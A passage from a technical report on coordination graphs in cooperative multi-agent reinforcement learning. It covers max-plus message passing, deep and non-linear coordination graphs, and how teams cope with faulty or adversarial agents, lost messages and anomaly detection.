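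In the first round, every message gives 1 for X and 1.5 for Y. Each agent's totals are then 2.5 for X and 3 for Y, so all three choose Y and earn 0. In the second round, every message gives 2.5 for both actions, so all three choose X and earn 1.5. In the third round, they choose Y again. The team keeps switching between these two joint actions and never finds the best one, while the message values keep growing.

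There are three common remedies. Subtracting the average $c_{ij}$ stops the growth but not the switching. Kok and Vlassis also compute the true joint value from time to time and keep the best joint action found so far, which gives 1.5 here. The third remedy is damping, which mixes each newly computed message $\hat{\mu}_{ij}$ with the previous one:

$$\mu_{ij}^{\text{new}} = (1 - d)\, \hat{\mu}_{ij} + d\, \mu_{ij}^{\text{old}}$$

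With $d = 0.3$, the difference between the two entries in each message converges to 0.25 in favour of Y. Each agent receives two such messages, which cancel its utility of 0.5 for X. The messages have converged, but every agent is indifferent between X and Y, and the agents have no basis for choosing which of them should play Y.

The triangle is an extreme case because its agents are identical and update in step. In Kok and Vlassis's random graphs, plain max-plus came close to the best joint action within a few rounds when agents had fewer than two neighbours on average. It did worse on denser graphs, where it switched between good and bad joint actions. Keeping the best joint action found gave near-optimal results on all their test sets, although the denser graphs needed more rounds. No theorem guarantees near-optimal results, since the known bounds on solution quality assume that the messages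 converge, and they may not on a graph with cycles.

### How a deep coordination graph works

Kok and Vlassis learned each payoff function as a table, for a graph chosen in advance, which restricted them to small problems. The deep coordination graph, or DCG, of Böhmer and colleagues replaces the tables with neural networks. It computes the joint value as follows:

1. A recurrent network, shared by all agents, turns each agent's history into an encoding $z_i$ of 64 numbers.
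2. A shared layer $u$ converts each agent's encoding into utilities.
3. Another shared layer $p$ takes the encodings of two connected agents and outputs a payoff for each pair of their actions. Since the same layer serves every edge, all pairs learn from the experience of any one of them.
4. DCG evaluates each payoff twice, once with agent $i$ listed first and once with agent $j$ first, and averages the two. The result then doesn't depend on how the agents are numbered, though two agents can still have different roles.
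5. An optional bias $v(s)$, used in the variant DCG-S, adds a number that depends on the true state. It doesn't depend on the actions, so it can't change which joint action ranks first, and the agents don't need it after training.

Together these give

$$Q_{tot} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i u(a_i \mid z_i) + \frac{1}{2|E|} \sum_{(i,j) \in E} \big[ p(a_i, a_j \mid z_i, z_j) + p(a_j, a_i \mid z_j, z_i) \big] + v(s)$$

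The constant divisors are there so that a trained DCG might transfer to a different graph, which Böhmer and colleagues did not test.

With many actions, the payoff tables become hard to learn. A StarCraft unit facing eight enemies has 13 actions, so a pair of units has 169 payoffs, and each training example updates only the one for the actions they took. DCG can therefore approximate the table by a sum of $K$ products:

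$$p(a_i, a_j \mid z_i, z_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{p}_k(a_i \mid z_i, z_j)\, \bar{p}_k(a_j \mid z_i, z_j)$$

With $K = 1$, the network outputs 26 numbers instead of 169. With $K = 13$, the formula can represent any table.

DCG is trained with the ordinary one-step target, using max-plus to choose the next joint action. After every round of messages, it computes the value of the current joint action and keeps the best one found so far. For $k$ rounds, $n$ agents, $m$ actions per agent and $|E|$ edges, the number of steps grows as $k\,m\,(n+m)\,|E|$. With eight fully connected agents and six actions each, this is about 2,400 steps per round (calculated here), compared with 1.7 million possible joint actions.

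### The A/B/C game with one edge

Two agents joined by an edge can represent the A/B/C game exactly, because the edge's payoff table can copy the game. Averaging over the partner's actions no longer distorts the learned values, and both agents choose A for a reward of 8, even after purely random training.

A single product is also enough (derived here, ignoring the constant divisors). Suppose each agent's utility is −12 for A and 0 for B and C, and the payoff is 32 for A/A and 0 everywhere else. The total is then $-24 + 32 = 8$ for A/A, −12 when exactly one agent plays A, and 0 otherwise. The utilities reflect the risk of playing A, and the payoff corrects them when both agents play it.

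If agent 2 gets stuck on B, the learned values for agent 1's replies are −12 for A and 0 for B and C. These are the true values, so if agent 1 knew of the fault, it would switch to B and close the response gap of 12.

With only two agents, however, the edge's value is the full joint value, so larger teams are a better test of whether pairwise values are enough.

### Predator-prey and StarCraft results

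Böhmer and colleagues used the predator-prey task with eight agents and eight prey. A joint catch removes the prey and both agents, so a team can make at most four catches, for a maximum return of 40 (calculated here). They trained each method several times from different random starting points and varied the penalty for trying to catch a prey alone.

Without a penalty, VDN did as well as a fully connected DCG. As the penalty rose, VDN became less reliable, and at 1.5 it failed completely, while DCG still reached the best return. At a penalty of 2, VDN, QMIX and independent learners all ended with a return of zero. QTRAN learned the task but needed many more samples. A coordination graph with separate networks for each edge also learned slowly, which shows how much DCG gains from sharing networks across edges. Low-rank payoffs sped up learning considerably, and even $K = 1$ did well. This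 fits the calculation for the A/B/C game if an agent mainly needs to know whether its partner is also trying to catch.

The choice of graph also affected whether training succeeded. Every run with the fully connected graph succeeded, but when the graph was a line, a cycle or a star, some runs came close to the best return and others ended at zero. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, the early successful catches happened between agents without a shared edge, so the team learned to avoid catching before any connected pair had been rewarded for it.

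On StarCraft, DCG with full payoff tables performed poorly, so Böhmer and colleagues used $K = 1$ on six maps. DCG-S clearly beat QMIX on MMM2, one of the hardest, and learned faster on an easy map with 32 suicidal enemies. QMIX did better on a map with only three agents. DCG-S and a version of VDN with the same state bias performed about equally on all the maps except the easy one, so the payoffs added little. Böhmer and colleagues conclude that SMAC probably doesn't suffer much from relative overgeneralisation. Plots showing that QMIX's mixing is nearly linear on two SMAC maps are consistent with this.

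### Constrained coordination graphs in 2026

In a June 2026 paper, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues apply these graphs to teams of three, four, six or ten agents that have to spread out over as many landmarks without colliding. Each agent has 25 actions. An edge connects every pair of agents, so the graph for ten agents has 45 edges and many cycles. Before each action, the team runs ten rounds of messages with a damping coefficient of 0.3, whether or not the messages have converged.

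For ten agents, this takes about 280,000 operations, while an exhaustive search would compare $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ joint actions. For three agents, exhaustive search takes slightly fewer operations. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues state that ten damped rounds give near-optimal joint actions for up to ten agents, but they give no figures to support this and don't compare damped with undamped messages. Their error bound includes a term for message-passing errors; this term is zero on trees. The bound divides the term by $1 - \gamma$, which multiplies it by 100 at their discount factor of 0.99.

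A shared network outputs two scores for each pair's joint action, one for covering landmarks and one for avoiding collisions. The team adds them up with a weight $\lambda$ on the second:

$$Q_{ij} = Q_{ij}^{\text{cover}} + \lambda\, Q_{ij}^{\text{safe}}$$

An operator can make the team more careful by raising $\lambda$, without retraining it. The agents also explore together, because the algorithm adds noise to the payoffs before message passing starts. The whole team then coordinates on the same altered values, instead of each agent taking random actions on its own.

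Unlike DCG, this method trains each pair separately, with a target that assumes both members will take the actions that are best for that pair. An agent in a team of ten belongs to nine pairs, and its best action may differ from one pair to another. The messages resolve such conflicts when the team acts, but the learned values don't account for them.

With ten agents and $\lambda = 0.2$, the team covered 27.6 per cent of the landmarks, with an average of 0.11 colliding pairs per step. DCG covered at most 22.4 per cent, with 0.23 colliding pairs. The comparison doesn't test message passing, since DCG uses it too. The methods also differ in how they reward each pair and treat collisions.

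The paper's claim to beat every other method at every level of safety is too strong. At $\lambda = 2$, the team of ten covered 12.2 per cent of the landmarks with 0.034 colliding pairs. A version of MAPPO trained to limit collisions covered 12.6 per cent with 0.025 colliding pairs, although its coverage varied greatly between the two training runs. The text also reports 70 to 82 per cent coverage for three agents, but the highest value in the paper's results table is 47.6 per cent.

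### Acting on what others report

A VDN or QMIX agent needs only its own history to act, but an agent in a coordination graph also needs its neighbours' messages. In DCG, the payoffs on its edges also depend on its neighbours' encodings. If each pair sends one message in each direction per round, a fully connected team of ten exchanges 900 messages of 25 numbers each over ten rounds before it can act (calculated here).

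A central computer can replace message passing between agents by collecting all the encodings and sending each agent its action. Guestrin and colleagues mention that agents with a common set of observations can instead each compute the whole team's joint action, without further communication. This works only if all the agents' copies of the observations match, since an agent with a corrupted copy might carry out its part of a different plan.

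Böhmer and colleagues argue that many tasks allow central or distributed control, such as running power grids, automated factories and taxi fleets. In their view, researchers often insist on separate execution only because the joint action space is so large. They built a second predator-prey task to show what a team can lose when its agents act separately. A single agent can catch a prey, but at each step a coin toss decides whether a catch gives a reward of 1 or −1. An indicator in one corner of the grid shows the result, and agents can see it only from the nine nearest positions.

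Agents that can't communicate have to find the indicator and drive the prey towards it. With DCG, one agent can stay near the indicator while the others use its encoding in their payoffs and catch prey elsewhere. The fully connected DCG came close to the best possible return. DCGs with line, cycle and star graphs did less well but still clearly beat QTRAN, QMIX, VDN and independent learners. However, when the whole team depends on one agent to observe the indicator, a fault in that agent's sensor could mislead all the others.

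The chain of three predators has a similar dependence. If the prey on the right escapes, agent 3's message to agent 2 becomes zero for both actions. Agent 2 then goes left, and its message to agent 1 changes back to 7 for catching and 1 for waiting. Agent 1 switches from waiting to catching, although its own observations have not changed and it never exchanges messages with agent 3. A false report from agent 3 would have the same effect.

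## Coordination graphs with one unreliable member

Agents in a coordination graph exchange messages to find good joint actions, and these messages can carry one agent's fault to its healthy teammates. The fault can therefore change every agent's action at the current time step, whereas in a VDN or QMIX team it changes only the faulty agent's action, because each agent acts on its own history. The harm depends on whether the agent's sensor, its messages or its communication link has failed. Böhmer and colleagues' predator-prey and StarCraft experiments with DCG did not include a faulty or adversarial agent, so the effects on DCG must be worked out from its formulas and from small examples.

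### A wrong observation

If one agent's sensor fails but the agent still computes correctly from what it sees, its encoding, its utility and the payoffs on all its edges will be wrong. Where the team also learns which edges to use, the wrong observation could change that choice too. If every pair is connected, each agent has $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ edges, a share of $2/n$. The table gives the numbers for eight agents (calculated here).

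| Graph | Edges | Edges of the most connected agent | Edges of the least connected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Cycle | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Star | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Every pair connected | 28 | 7 | 7 |

Each edge joins two agents, so an agent belongs to an average of $2/n$ of the edges in any graph, here a quarter. Removing edges changes only how evenly these shares are spread among the agents. In a star, a faulty sensor on the central agent corrupts every payoff, while one on an outer agent corrupts a single payoff.

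A quarter of the payoffs need not account for a quarter of the joint value. DCG divides the sum of the payoffs by the number of edges, so with 28 edges, a joint catch that adds 10 to the joint value through one edge alone needs a payoff of 280 on that edge. An error in a single payoff this large can change the whole plan.

In the chain of three predators, passing on a wrong observation can help or hurt (both cases are worked out here). Agent 1 is next to a prey on the left, and agent 3 is next to one on the right. Agent 2 can help catch either one, for a joint value of 7 on the left or 10 on the right.

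Suppose first that agent 3's sensor misses its prey, which agent 2 can't see either. Agent 3 waits, and its message no longer favours the right, so agents 1 and 2 catch the prey on the left for 7. They would have got 0 if they had kept to the original plan. They have adapted to agent 3's mistake without knowing about it, and the response gap is zero.

If instead there is no prey on the right but agent 3's sensor shows one, agent 2 goes right and agent 1 waits. The team gets 0, assuming there is no penalty for trying to catch prey that isn't there. Agents 1 and 2 could have earned 7, so the response gap is 7. They would have earned it without messages from agent 3.

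Sharing a payoff table also protects against some mismatches. In the A/B/C game (8 if both agents play A, −12 if exactly one does, 0 otherwise), suppose a faulty sensor makes agent 2 believe it is in a situation where B is best. Agents that choose separately then play A and B, and score −12. Two agents joined by an edge use one table, computed from both agents' encodings. If that table resembles the one for either situation, they play A/A or B/B, and score 8 or 0. But the two encodings contradict each other, which rarely happens in training, so the network's table may resemble neither.

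### A false message

An agent can send a false message only if the agents run max-plus themselves. If a central computer collects the encodings and runs max-plus, a faulty agent can only supply a false encoding.

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, has no utility of its own for either, and receives the messages (4, 0) and (0, 3). The totals are 4 and 3, so it takes the first action. If the second sender replaces its message with (0, 10), the totals become 4 and 10, and the agent switches to the second action.

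Subtracting the mean from each message doesn't prevent this. The honest message becomes (2, −2) and the false one (−5, 5). The false message's entries still differ by 10, and the second action still wins, by 3 to −3. Because the receiver adds up its messages, a sender who exaggerates enough can make it choose any action, however many honest neighbours disagree, just as one false GPS report can shift an average of coordinates to any location.

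One defence is to clip each message by limiting the gap between its entries to some number $c$. This isn't enough with only one honest neighbour, whose message here has a gap of 4. If $c$ is below 4, the honest and false messages are both clipped to a gap of $c$ and tie, and if $c$ is above 4, the false message keeps a larger gap and determines the action. Clipping works when several honest neighbours strongly prefer the same action, since their combined messages then outweigh the false one.

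Clipping also removes information from honest messages. In the chain of three predators, a limit of 5 reduces the gaps in the messages to agent 2 from 6 and 10 to 5 each. The two messages then cancel, and agent 2 goes left because of its own utility of 1 for doing so. But its message to agent 3 still favours catching by 10 to 6, so agent 3 tries to catch its prey alone. The team gets $1 + 6 - 2 = 5$ instead of 10, although no agent is faulty (calculated here).

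A limit that depends on the edge avoids this cost (the argument is made here and doesn't come from the papers). Whatever messages an honest agent $i$ has received, its own message to agent $j$ satisfies

$$\mu_{ij}(a_j) - \mu_{ij}(a_j') \ \le\ \max_{a_i} \big[ Q_{ij}(a_i, a_j) - Q_{ij}(a_i, a_j') \big]$$

This is because the action $a_i$ that maximises the entry for $a_j$ is also available when agent $j$ plays $a_j'$, and only the payoff on the edge between the two agents changes. The receiver can therefore compute the largest gap between entries that an honest message could contain and reduce any larger gap to that limit. With damping, the limit must also allow for the zeros that messages start from. In the example with two actions, if the payoff on the second edge can change by at most 3.5, the receiver reduces (0, 10) to (0, 3.5) and keeps its first action. It leaves the honest message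 (0, 3) unchanged.

The inequality also limits how much a false message can grow as it passes through the graph, because honest agents that pass it on can't exaggerate it beyond the range of their own payoffs.

In DCG, the payoffs on an edge depend on both agents' encodings, so a dishonest sender could try to widen the permitted range by sending a false encoding. If the recurrent network is a GRU, a common type whose outputs always lie between −1 and 1, the receiver can reject encodings with values outside those limits. This bounds the payoffs and therefore the permitted gaps.

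An adversarial agent can still do harm within these limits. In the chain, an honest message from agent 3 can favour the right by up to 12, and agent 2 gives up only 7 by going right. Agent 3 can so attract agent 2 and then refuse to catch, leaving the team with 0 instead of 7. It can do this without lying, because its honest message already favours the right by 10.

With fewer edges, a lying agent reaches fewer agents directly, but in a connected graph its false numbers can still influence the rest through other agents' messages. Splitting the graph into separate groups would confine the false numbers to one group, but the groups could no longer coordinate with each other. Sparse graphs also made DCG's training less reliable. If receivers clip their messages, a lie has more effect in a sparse graph because each receiver has fewer honest neighbours whose messages can outweigh it.

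### Lost and late messages

Communication can also fail without any agent sending false information. If agent 3's outgoing link in the chain is broken from the start, agent 2 receives zeros in place of agent 3's messages and goes left to help agent 1. But agent 3 still receives agent 2's messages, which favour catching by 10 to 7, so it tries to catch alone. The team gets 5 instead of 10 (calculated here).

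Zivan, Rachmut and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Asynchronous Execution and Imperfect Communication on Max-sum Belief Propagation*, simulated larger failures with 50 agents. Max-sum is another name for max-plus. In the usual synchronous version, each agent waits for messages from all its neighbours before sending its own, so a single lost message can stop the algorithm permanently. In the asynchronous version, an agent responds whenever a message arrives, using the latest message it has from each of its other neighbours. The simulation delayed messages at random, lost 30 to 90 per cent of them, or did both, on several types of graph.

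Plain max-sum often found better solutions when more messages were lost, because it counts the same information repeatedly on a graph with cycles, and losing messages slows this down. Damped max-sum, which gave a weight of 0.9 to the previous message, found worse solutions on the random graphs as losses increased. Delays affected it very little.

A third version combined damping with splitting, which replaces each payoff function with two slightly unequal parts that add up to it. This version quickly found good solutions at every level of message loss. On dense graphs, damping alone did better when few messages were lost, but its results got worse as losses increased.

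Zivan and colleagues found that the quality of the damped versions' solutions depended mainly on how many messages the agents had received, regardless of the delays or the share of messages lost. A team that has time to keep sending may therefore be able to make up for lost messages. A team that acts after ten rounds, as in the constrained coordination graphs of 2026, has less opportunity to do so. With 90 per cent loss, each agent would receive on average one message from each neighbour before acting, and 35 per cent of the connections would deliver nothing in a given direction (calculated here). The simulated losses affected the whole team, so they don't show what happens when a single agent becomes silent.

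### Agents that decide at different times

Agents may also update their actions at different times. *Conditional Max-Sum for Asynchronous Multiagent Decision Making* (Troullinos, Papamichail and colleagues, 2025) studies this for automated vehicles on a road without lanes. Each vehicle chooses its sideways position and coordinates with nearby vehicles so that faster ones can overtake.

Standard max-sum assumes that connected agents will all change their actions together. In Conditional Max-Sum, each vehicle broadcasts its current choice $a_k^*$ and an estimate $t_k$ of when it will next update, along with its messages. When vehicle $i$ evaluates its options, it treats its neighbour $k$ as follows:

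$$\mu_{ki}(a_i) = \begin{cases} \max_{a_k} \big[ Q_{ik}(a_i, a_k) + q_k(a_k) \big] & \text{if } t_k - t_i \le t_e \\ Q_{ik}(a_i, a_k^*) + q_k(a_k^*) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $q_k$ combines the messages vehicle $k$ has received from its other neighbours, and $t_e$ is a small tolerance. If the neighbour will update before vehicle $i$ or at about the same time, vehicle $i$ assumes that the neighbour will cooperate. Otherwise, vehicle $i$ treats the neighbour's current position as fixed.

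In a small test in which faster vehicles had to overtake slower ones, vehicles using Conditional Max-Sum differed from their desired speeds by 1.48 metres per second on average, compared with 2.00 for standard max-sum and 2.53 for a rule-based method without communication. The advantage over standard max-sum was smaller on a simulated highway with 10,000 vehicles an hour (1.64 against 1.71) and almost disappeared at 15,000 (2.21 against 2.22). Troullinos and colleagues attribute this to frequent changes in which vehicles are connected.

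They treat message delays as a separate problem and don't test for faults. But the second case of their formula would also suit an agent with a jammed motor, if it accurately reported that it won't move for a long time. An agent that reports false times could make its neighbours rely on a move that never happens (both points are inferences made here).

### Uncertain information and uncertain payoffs

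If a teammate can't communicate at all, the others can average over what it might know. *Exploiting Structure in Cooperative Bayesian Games* (Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan, 2012) gives the example of two firefighters who both know that the house between them is on fire. Each also gets a noisy observation of a second house that the other firefighter can't see. Each firefighter needs a rule that gives an action for every possible observation. The team scores a pair of rules by its average payoff over all combinations of observations, weighted by probability. The paper shows that max-sum can search for good rules efficiently if each payoff involves only a few agents.

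This requires known probabilities, which a team may not have for a fault. Wu and Jennings (2013), in *Regret-Based Multi-Agent Coordination with Uncertain Task Rewards*, instead minimise the worst-case regret. In their disaster-response example, the reward for each task depends on unknown conditions such as weather or fire damage. If $b$ is a possible set of probabilities for these conditions and $V(b, \mathbf{a})$ is the expected value of a joint action, the team chooses

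$$\arg\min_{\mathbf{a}}\ \max_{b}\ \max_{\mathbf{a}'}\ \big[ V(b, \mathbf{a}') - V(b, \mathbf{a}) \big]$$

The expression in brackets is the regret, or how much more the team could have earned if it had known $b$. The algorithm alternates between two runs of max-sum. The first finds the joint action with the lowest worst-case regret over the scenarios collected so far, and the second searches for a new scenario in which that action has higher regret. The algorithm stops when the second run finds none.

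Wu and Jennings state that this is optimal on graphs without cycles, but their message rule can miss the best choice even there (checked here). Each message contains a list of regrets, one per scenario, and the rule passes on only the list with the smallest maximum. Given (5, 0) and (4, 4), it passes on (4, 4). If another task then adds (0, 5), the total is (4, 9), whereas the discarded list would have given (5, 5). The receiver may therefore choose a different action with regrets of (7, 7).

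Wu and Jennings's method is designed for uncertain rewards, but if a teammate's action is the unknown condition, a healthy agent's regret equals the response gap (this connection is ours). In the A/B/C game, agent 1's largest possible gap is 12 if it plays A and 20 if it plays B, so it minimises worst-case regret by playing A. A faulty sensor is harder to fit into the model because it corrupts all of an agent's edges at once, while Wu and Jennings assume that the unknown conditions are independent.

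### Planning around a known fault

Once the team knows what a faulty agent will do, a coordination graph has a clear advantage over separate utilities. The team can fix that agent's action and maximise over the rest. If agent $j$ is stuck on $b$, each of its neighbours adds the payoff on their shared edge to its own utility:

$$\tilde{Q}_i(a_i) = Q_i(a_i) + Q_{ij}(a_i, b)$$

The faulty agent and its edges then drop out of the problem. With eight agents and every pair connected, seven agents and 21 edges remain. Max-plus or variable elimination can solve this smaller problem without retraining, and the same method works for several known faults. Removing an agent can also make the search easier, because it may break a cycle.

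Holding the faulty agent's action fixed eliminates the response gap in both examples. The gap was 12 in the A/B/C game when agent 2 is stuck on B, and 7 in the chain of predators when agent 3 can only wait.

VDN, QMIX and QTRAN agents can't adjust in this way with the single rankings they keep after training.

The payoff network also receives more examples of unusual action pairs than a network for the whole team would. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and six actions per agent, two given agents explore a particular pair of non-greedy actions once in 14,400 steps on average. DCG uses the same network for all 28 edges, so if the pairs of agents are in comparable situations, the network receives such an example about once in 514 steps (calculated here).

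Deleting the faulty agent's edges is less reliable than holding its action fixed. In the A/B/C game, deleting the edge works if agent 1's utilities are −12 for A and 0 for B and C, because B's utility is already higher than A's. But a network could represent the same game with utilities of zero and all the values in the payoff table. Deleting the edge would then leave agent 1 indifferent between A and B.

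The learned values also estimate the return as if the faulty agent will recover at the next step, so a plan around a permanent fault may be best only for the current step. If the agent's sensor is also broken, the payoffs on its edges depend on a false encoding, even when its action is known.

### Predicting an unfamiliar teammate

A healthy agent can usually only guess what a teammate will do. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for a single learner that joins teammates it has never trained with. The teammates can enter or leave at any time, and the learner controls only its own actions.

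Graph-based policy learning, or GPL, has three parts. A recurrent network summarises how each teammate has behaved so far. A second network uses such summaries to predict the probability $p_j(a_j)$ of each teammate's next action. The third part is a coordination graph that connects every pair of agents and estimates the learner's future reward. The learner then averages over the predictions:

$$\bar{Q}(a_i) = Q_i(a_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} \sum_{a_j} p_j(a_j)\, Q_{ij}(a_i, a_j) + \text{terms that don't depend on } a_i$$

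For the learner, being certain that teammate $j$ will play $b$ is the same as fixing $j$'s action to $b$. Because the graph has only single and pairwise terms, computation grows with the square of the team size rather than exponentially. The learner doesn't need max-plus because it chooses only its own action.

In the A/B/C game, a learner that expects its partner to play A with 90 per cent probability values A at 6 and B at −10.8. If the partner keeps playing B and the learner's estimate of that probability falls to 10 per cent, it values A at −10 and B at −1.2, so it switches (calculated here).

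Rahman and colleagues tested GPL in three fully observable games. In level-based foraging, agents collect objects, which may take several agents working together. In Wolfpack, at least two hunters have to surround a prey, and a hunter that stands next to a prey alone gets a penalty of 0.5. In FortAttack, the learner helps to defend a fort. They trained with teams of up to three agents and tested with teams of up to five. The table gives the average test returns.

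| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL with soft policy iteration | 2.40 | 37.61 | 16.82 |
| GPL with Q-learning | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |
| Graph network, no predictions | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
| Graph network, predictions as extra input | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1.41 | 20.57 | −3.51 |
| MADDPG (trained as a team) | 0.91 | 19.20 | −4.83 |
| DGN (trained as a team) | 0.64 | 2.18 | −5.98 |

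The fourth row is the most informative comparison, because that method has the same type of prediction network but feeds the predictions into a general value network. GPL's advantage over it suggests that using the predictions to weight payoffs matters, especially for team sizes the learner hasn't encountered before. The agents in the last two rows had trained together as a team before one of them joined unfamiliar teammates. They did better with their original partners, which suggests that they had learned to rely on particular behaviour from their team.

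The teammates in these tests were unfamiliar but not hostile. An adversarial agent could cooperate until the learner relies on it, then change its behaviour when this would do the most harm. GPL also assumes that each teammate's behaviour stays fixed while it is in the team, and an agent that fails partway through breaks this assumption. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) extends the method to partial observability, where the learner may not see what a failed teammate is doing.

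### Detecting a misbehaving teammate

To plan around a fault, the team first has to notice it. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents watch each other for unexpected actions. After the team has finished training, each agent learns to predict every teammate's next action from its own observations. At each step, it compares the probability of the action the teammate took with that of the most likely action. The average of the logarithms is a normality score:

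$$c_t = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{l=1}^{t} \log \frac{p_l(a_l)}{\max_{a} p_l(a)}$$

A teammate that always takes the most likely action scores 0. If the most likely action has a probability of 0.8 and the teammate takes an action whose probability is 0.01, that step contributes −4.4. When the score falls below a threshold, the observer treats the teammate as compromised. Dividing by the highest probability keeps the score from falling much when the observer has no clear expectation.

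They tested the detector with QMIX teams on two SMAC maps and a predator-prey task, and with another learning method on level-based foraging. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Against an attacker that controlled one agent's actions, the area was 1 on both SMAC maps and about 0.98 on the other tasks. Against corrupted observations, it was at least 0.96 except in foraging, where it was 0.873. On a SMAC map with ten agents and up to 150 steps per battle, detection took fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms.

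An attacker that knows about the detector is harder to catch. Kazari and colleagues trained such attackers to reduce the team's reward while keeping their normality scores high. In most tasks, attackers that stayed hidden did little damage, because they had to behave almost normally. But in the foraging task, one did as much damage as the strongest unrestricted attack, and the detector caught it only about 20 per cent of the time. They suggest that this can happen when agents see too little of the same situation to judge each other, or when a task requires such exact cooperation that a small deviation ruins it.

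The original detector needs a limited list of actions. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) handles agents with continuous controls, such as robots, by predicting a normal distribution over the teammate's next action. When the predicted distribution is correct and the action has $d$ dimensions, the detector's score averages $-d/2$ in every situation. The detector adds up deviations above and below this average over time, so it can also flag an agent whose actions match the predictions too closely. Its area under the curve was above 0.95 against the most damaging attacks in all four test environments.

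An alarm from even a very accurate detector may not justify a change of plan. Suppose that agent 2 gets stuck on B in one episode out of 1,000, and that the detector always detects this but also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal episodes. Only about 9 per cent of alarms are real. In the A/B/C game, agents that can communicate could respond to an alarm by switching to B/B, which gives 0 whether or not agent 2 is stuck. Keeping to A/A gives $8 - 20p$ on average, where $p$ is the probability that the alarm is real. Switching is better only if $p$ is above 40 per cent, so at 9 per cent the team should keep to A/A until it has stronger evidence (calculated here).

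These detectors also judge agents only by their actions. On a coordination graph, a faulty agent can act normally while its false messages make a healthy neighbour act abnormally, and the detector might then flag the neighbour (our inference). Comparing each message with the largest gap that its edge allows would catch some false messages at their source, but would miss those within the limit.

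## Non-linear mixing and learned edges in coordination graphs

Capping false messages and planning around a known fault both rely on an ordinary coordination graph adding up its payoffs with fixed weights and having its edges chosen in advance. Newer methods include non-linear coordination graphs, which combine the payoffs in a neural network, and methods that learn which edges to use. Both kinds often outperform DCG when every agent works properly. But in these methods a faulty agent can change how much the payoffs between two healthy agents count, or whether those two agents share an edge.

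### A mixing network for payoffs

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs*, replace DCG's sum with a mixing network similar to QMIX's. Its input $\mathbf{q}$ contains every utility and every payoff. With one hidden layer, the joint value is

$$\mathbf{z} = W_0(s)\,\mathbf{q} + \mathbf{b}_0(s), \qquad Q_{tot} = \mathbf{w}_1(s)^{\top} \sigma(\mathbf{z}) + b_1(s), \qquad \mathbf{w}_1(s) \ge 0$$

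The function $\sigma$ is a LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A hypernetwork computes all the weights from the global state $s$. The weights in $W_0$ may have either sign, but those in later layers can't be negative.

A team that uses a non-linear coordination graph, unlike a QMIX team, must keep its mixing network after training because the network's weights help determine which joint action ranks first. It therefore needs the global state, or a good substitute, whenever it acts. If it assembles that state from the agents' observations, one faulty sensor can corrupt the mixing weights directly. Both the need for the state and this risk are inferences from the formula.

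### Solving one linear piece at a time

In max-plus, each agent summarises its side of the graph as one number for each action a neighbour can take. This works only if a payoff contributes the same amount to the total whatever happens elsewhere in the graph.

An example constructed for this report shows how that can fail. Agent 2 can help agent 1, for a payoff of 10 on edge 1–2, or agent 3, for a payoff of 2 on edge 2–3. The other of these two payoffs is then 0. Agents 4 and 5 share an edge of their own and have no connection to the first three. The mixing network has two hidden units, no biases and $\alpha = 0.1$:

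$$Q_{tot} = \sigma(q_{12} + q_{45}) + \sigma(q_{23})$$

If $q_{45}$ is 1, helping agent 1 gives $11 + 0 = 11$ and helping agent 3 gives $1 + 2 = 3$. If $q_{45}$ is −20, the first unit's input is negative for both actions. Helping agent 1 then gives $0.1 \times (-10) = -1$, and helping agent 3 gives $0.1 \times (-20) + 2 = 0$. Agent 2's best action depends on $q_{45}$, but no message about $q_{45}$ can reach that agent.

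Kang and colleagues use the fact that the network is linear once each hidden unit's slope is fixed at 1 or $\alpha$. For any such activation pattern, $Q_{tot}$ is a weighted sum of utilities and payoffs, so max-plus can search for the best joint action. But that joint action may produce a different pattern from the one assumed, and then its computed value is wrong.

Their Lemma 1 proves that a wrong pattern never gives too high a value. With one hidden layer, the reason is short. Since $\alpha \le 1$, $\sigma(z)$ is the larger of $z$ and $\alpha z$, and because the output weights $w_k$ aren't negative, the correct slopes are the ones that give the highest total:

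$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{a}) = \max_{\mathbf{c}} \Big[ b_1 + \sum_k w_k\, c_k\, z_k(\mathbf{a}) \Big], \qquad c_k \in \{\alpha, 1\}$$

A negative weight would turn its unit's maximum into a minimum, and a wrong pattern could then overestimate.

Lemma 2 follows by swapping two maxima. The best joint action over all patterns is the same whether we first maximise over patterns or first over actions, so the team can solve each pattern separately and keep the best result. For the example with $q_{45} = -20$, the four patterns give these values:

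| Slopes of the two units | Agent 2 helps agent 1 | Agent 2 helps agent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −10 | −18 |
| 1 and 0.1 | −10 | −19.8 |
| 0.1 and 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | −1 | −1.8 |

The highest number in each column is that action's true value, and the highest number in the table belongs to the best action.

With $m$ hidden units there are $2^m$ patterns, so trying them all with ten units takes 1,024 runs of max-plus. The faster iterative search starts with all slopes at 1, runs max-plus, and checks which pattern the resulting joint action produces. If the pattern differs, the search moves to it and repeats. The value never falls from one step to the next, because the old joint action is still available under its true pattern. In the example, the search first finds "help agent 1", moves to slopes of 0.1 and 1, finds "help agent 3" and stops after two runs. In general, the search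 guarantees only a local optimum, which is a joint action that is the best under its own pattern. An optional random jump to an unvisited pattern improves the odds of finding the global optimum.

Both guarantees assume that max-plus solves each linear problem exactly. Kang and colleagues connect every pair of agents, which creates many cycles in the graph, and run four rounds of messages, so max-plus may miss the best joint action. They acknowledge this and argue that the search then succeeds with a correspondingly lower probability.

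### A game that pairs can't represent

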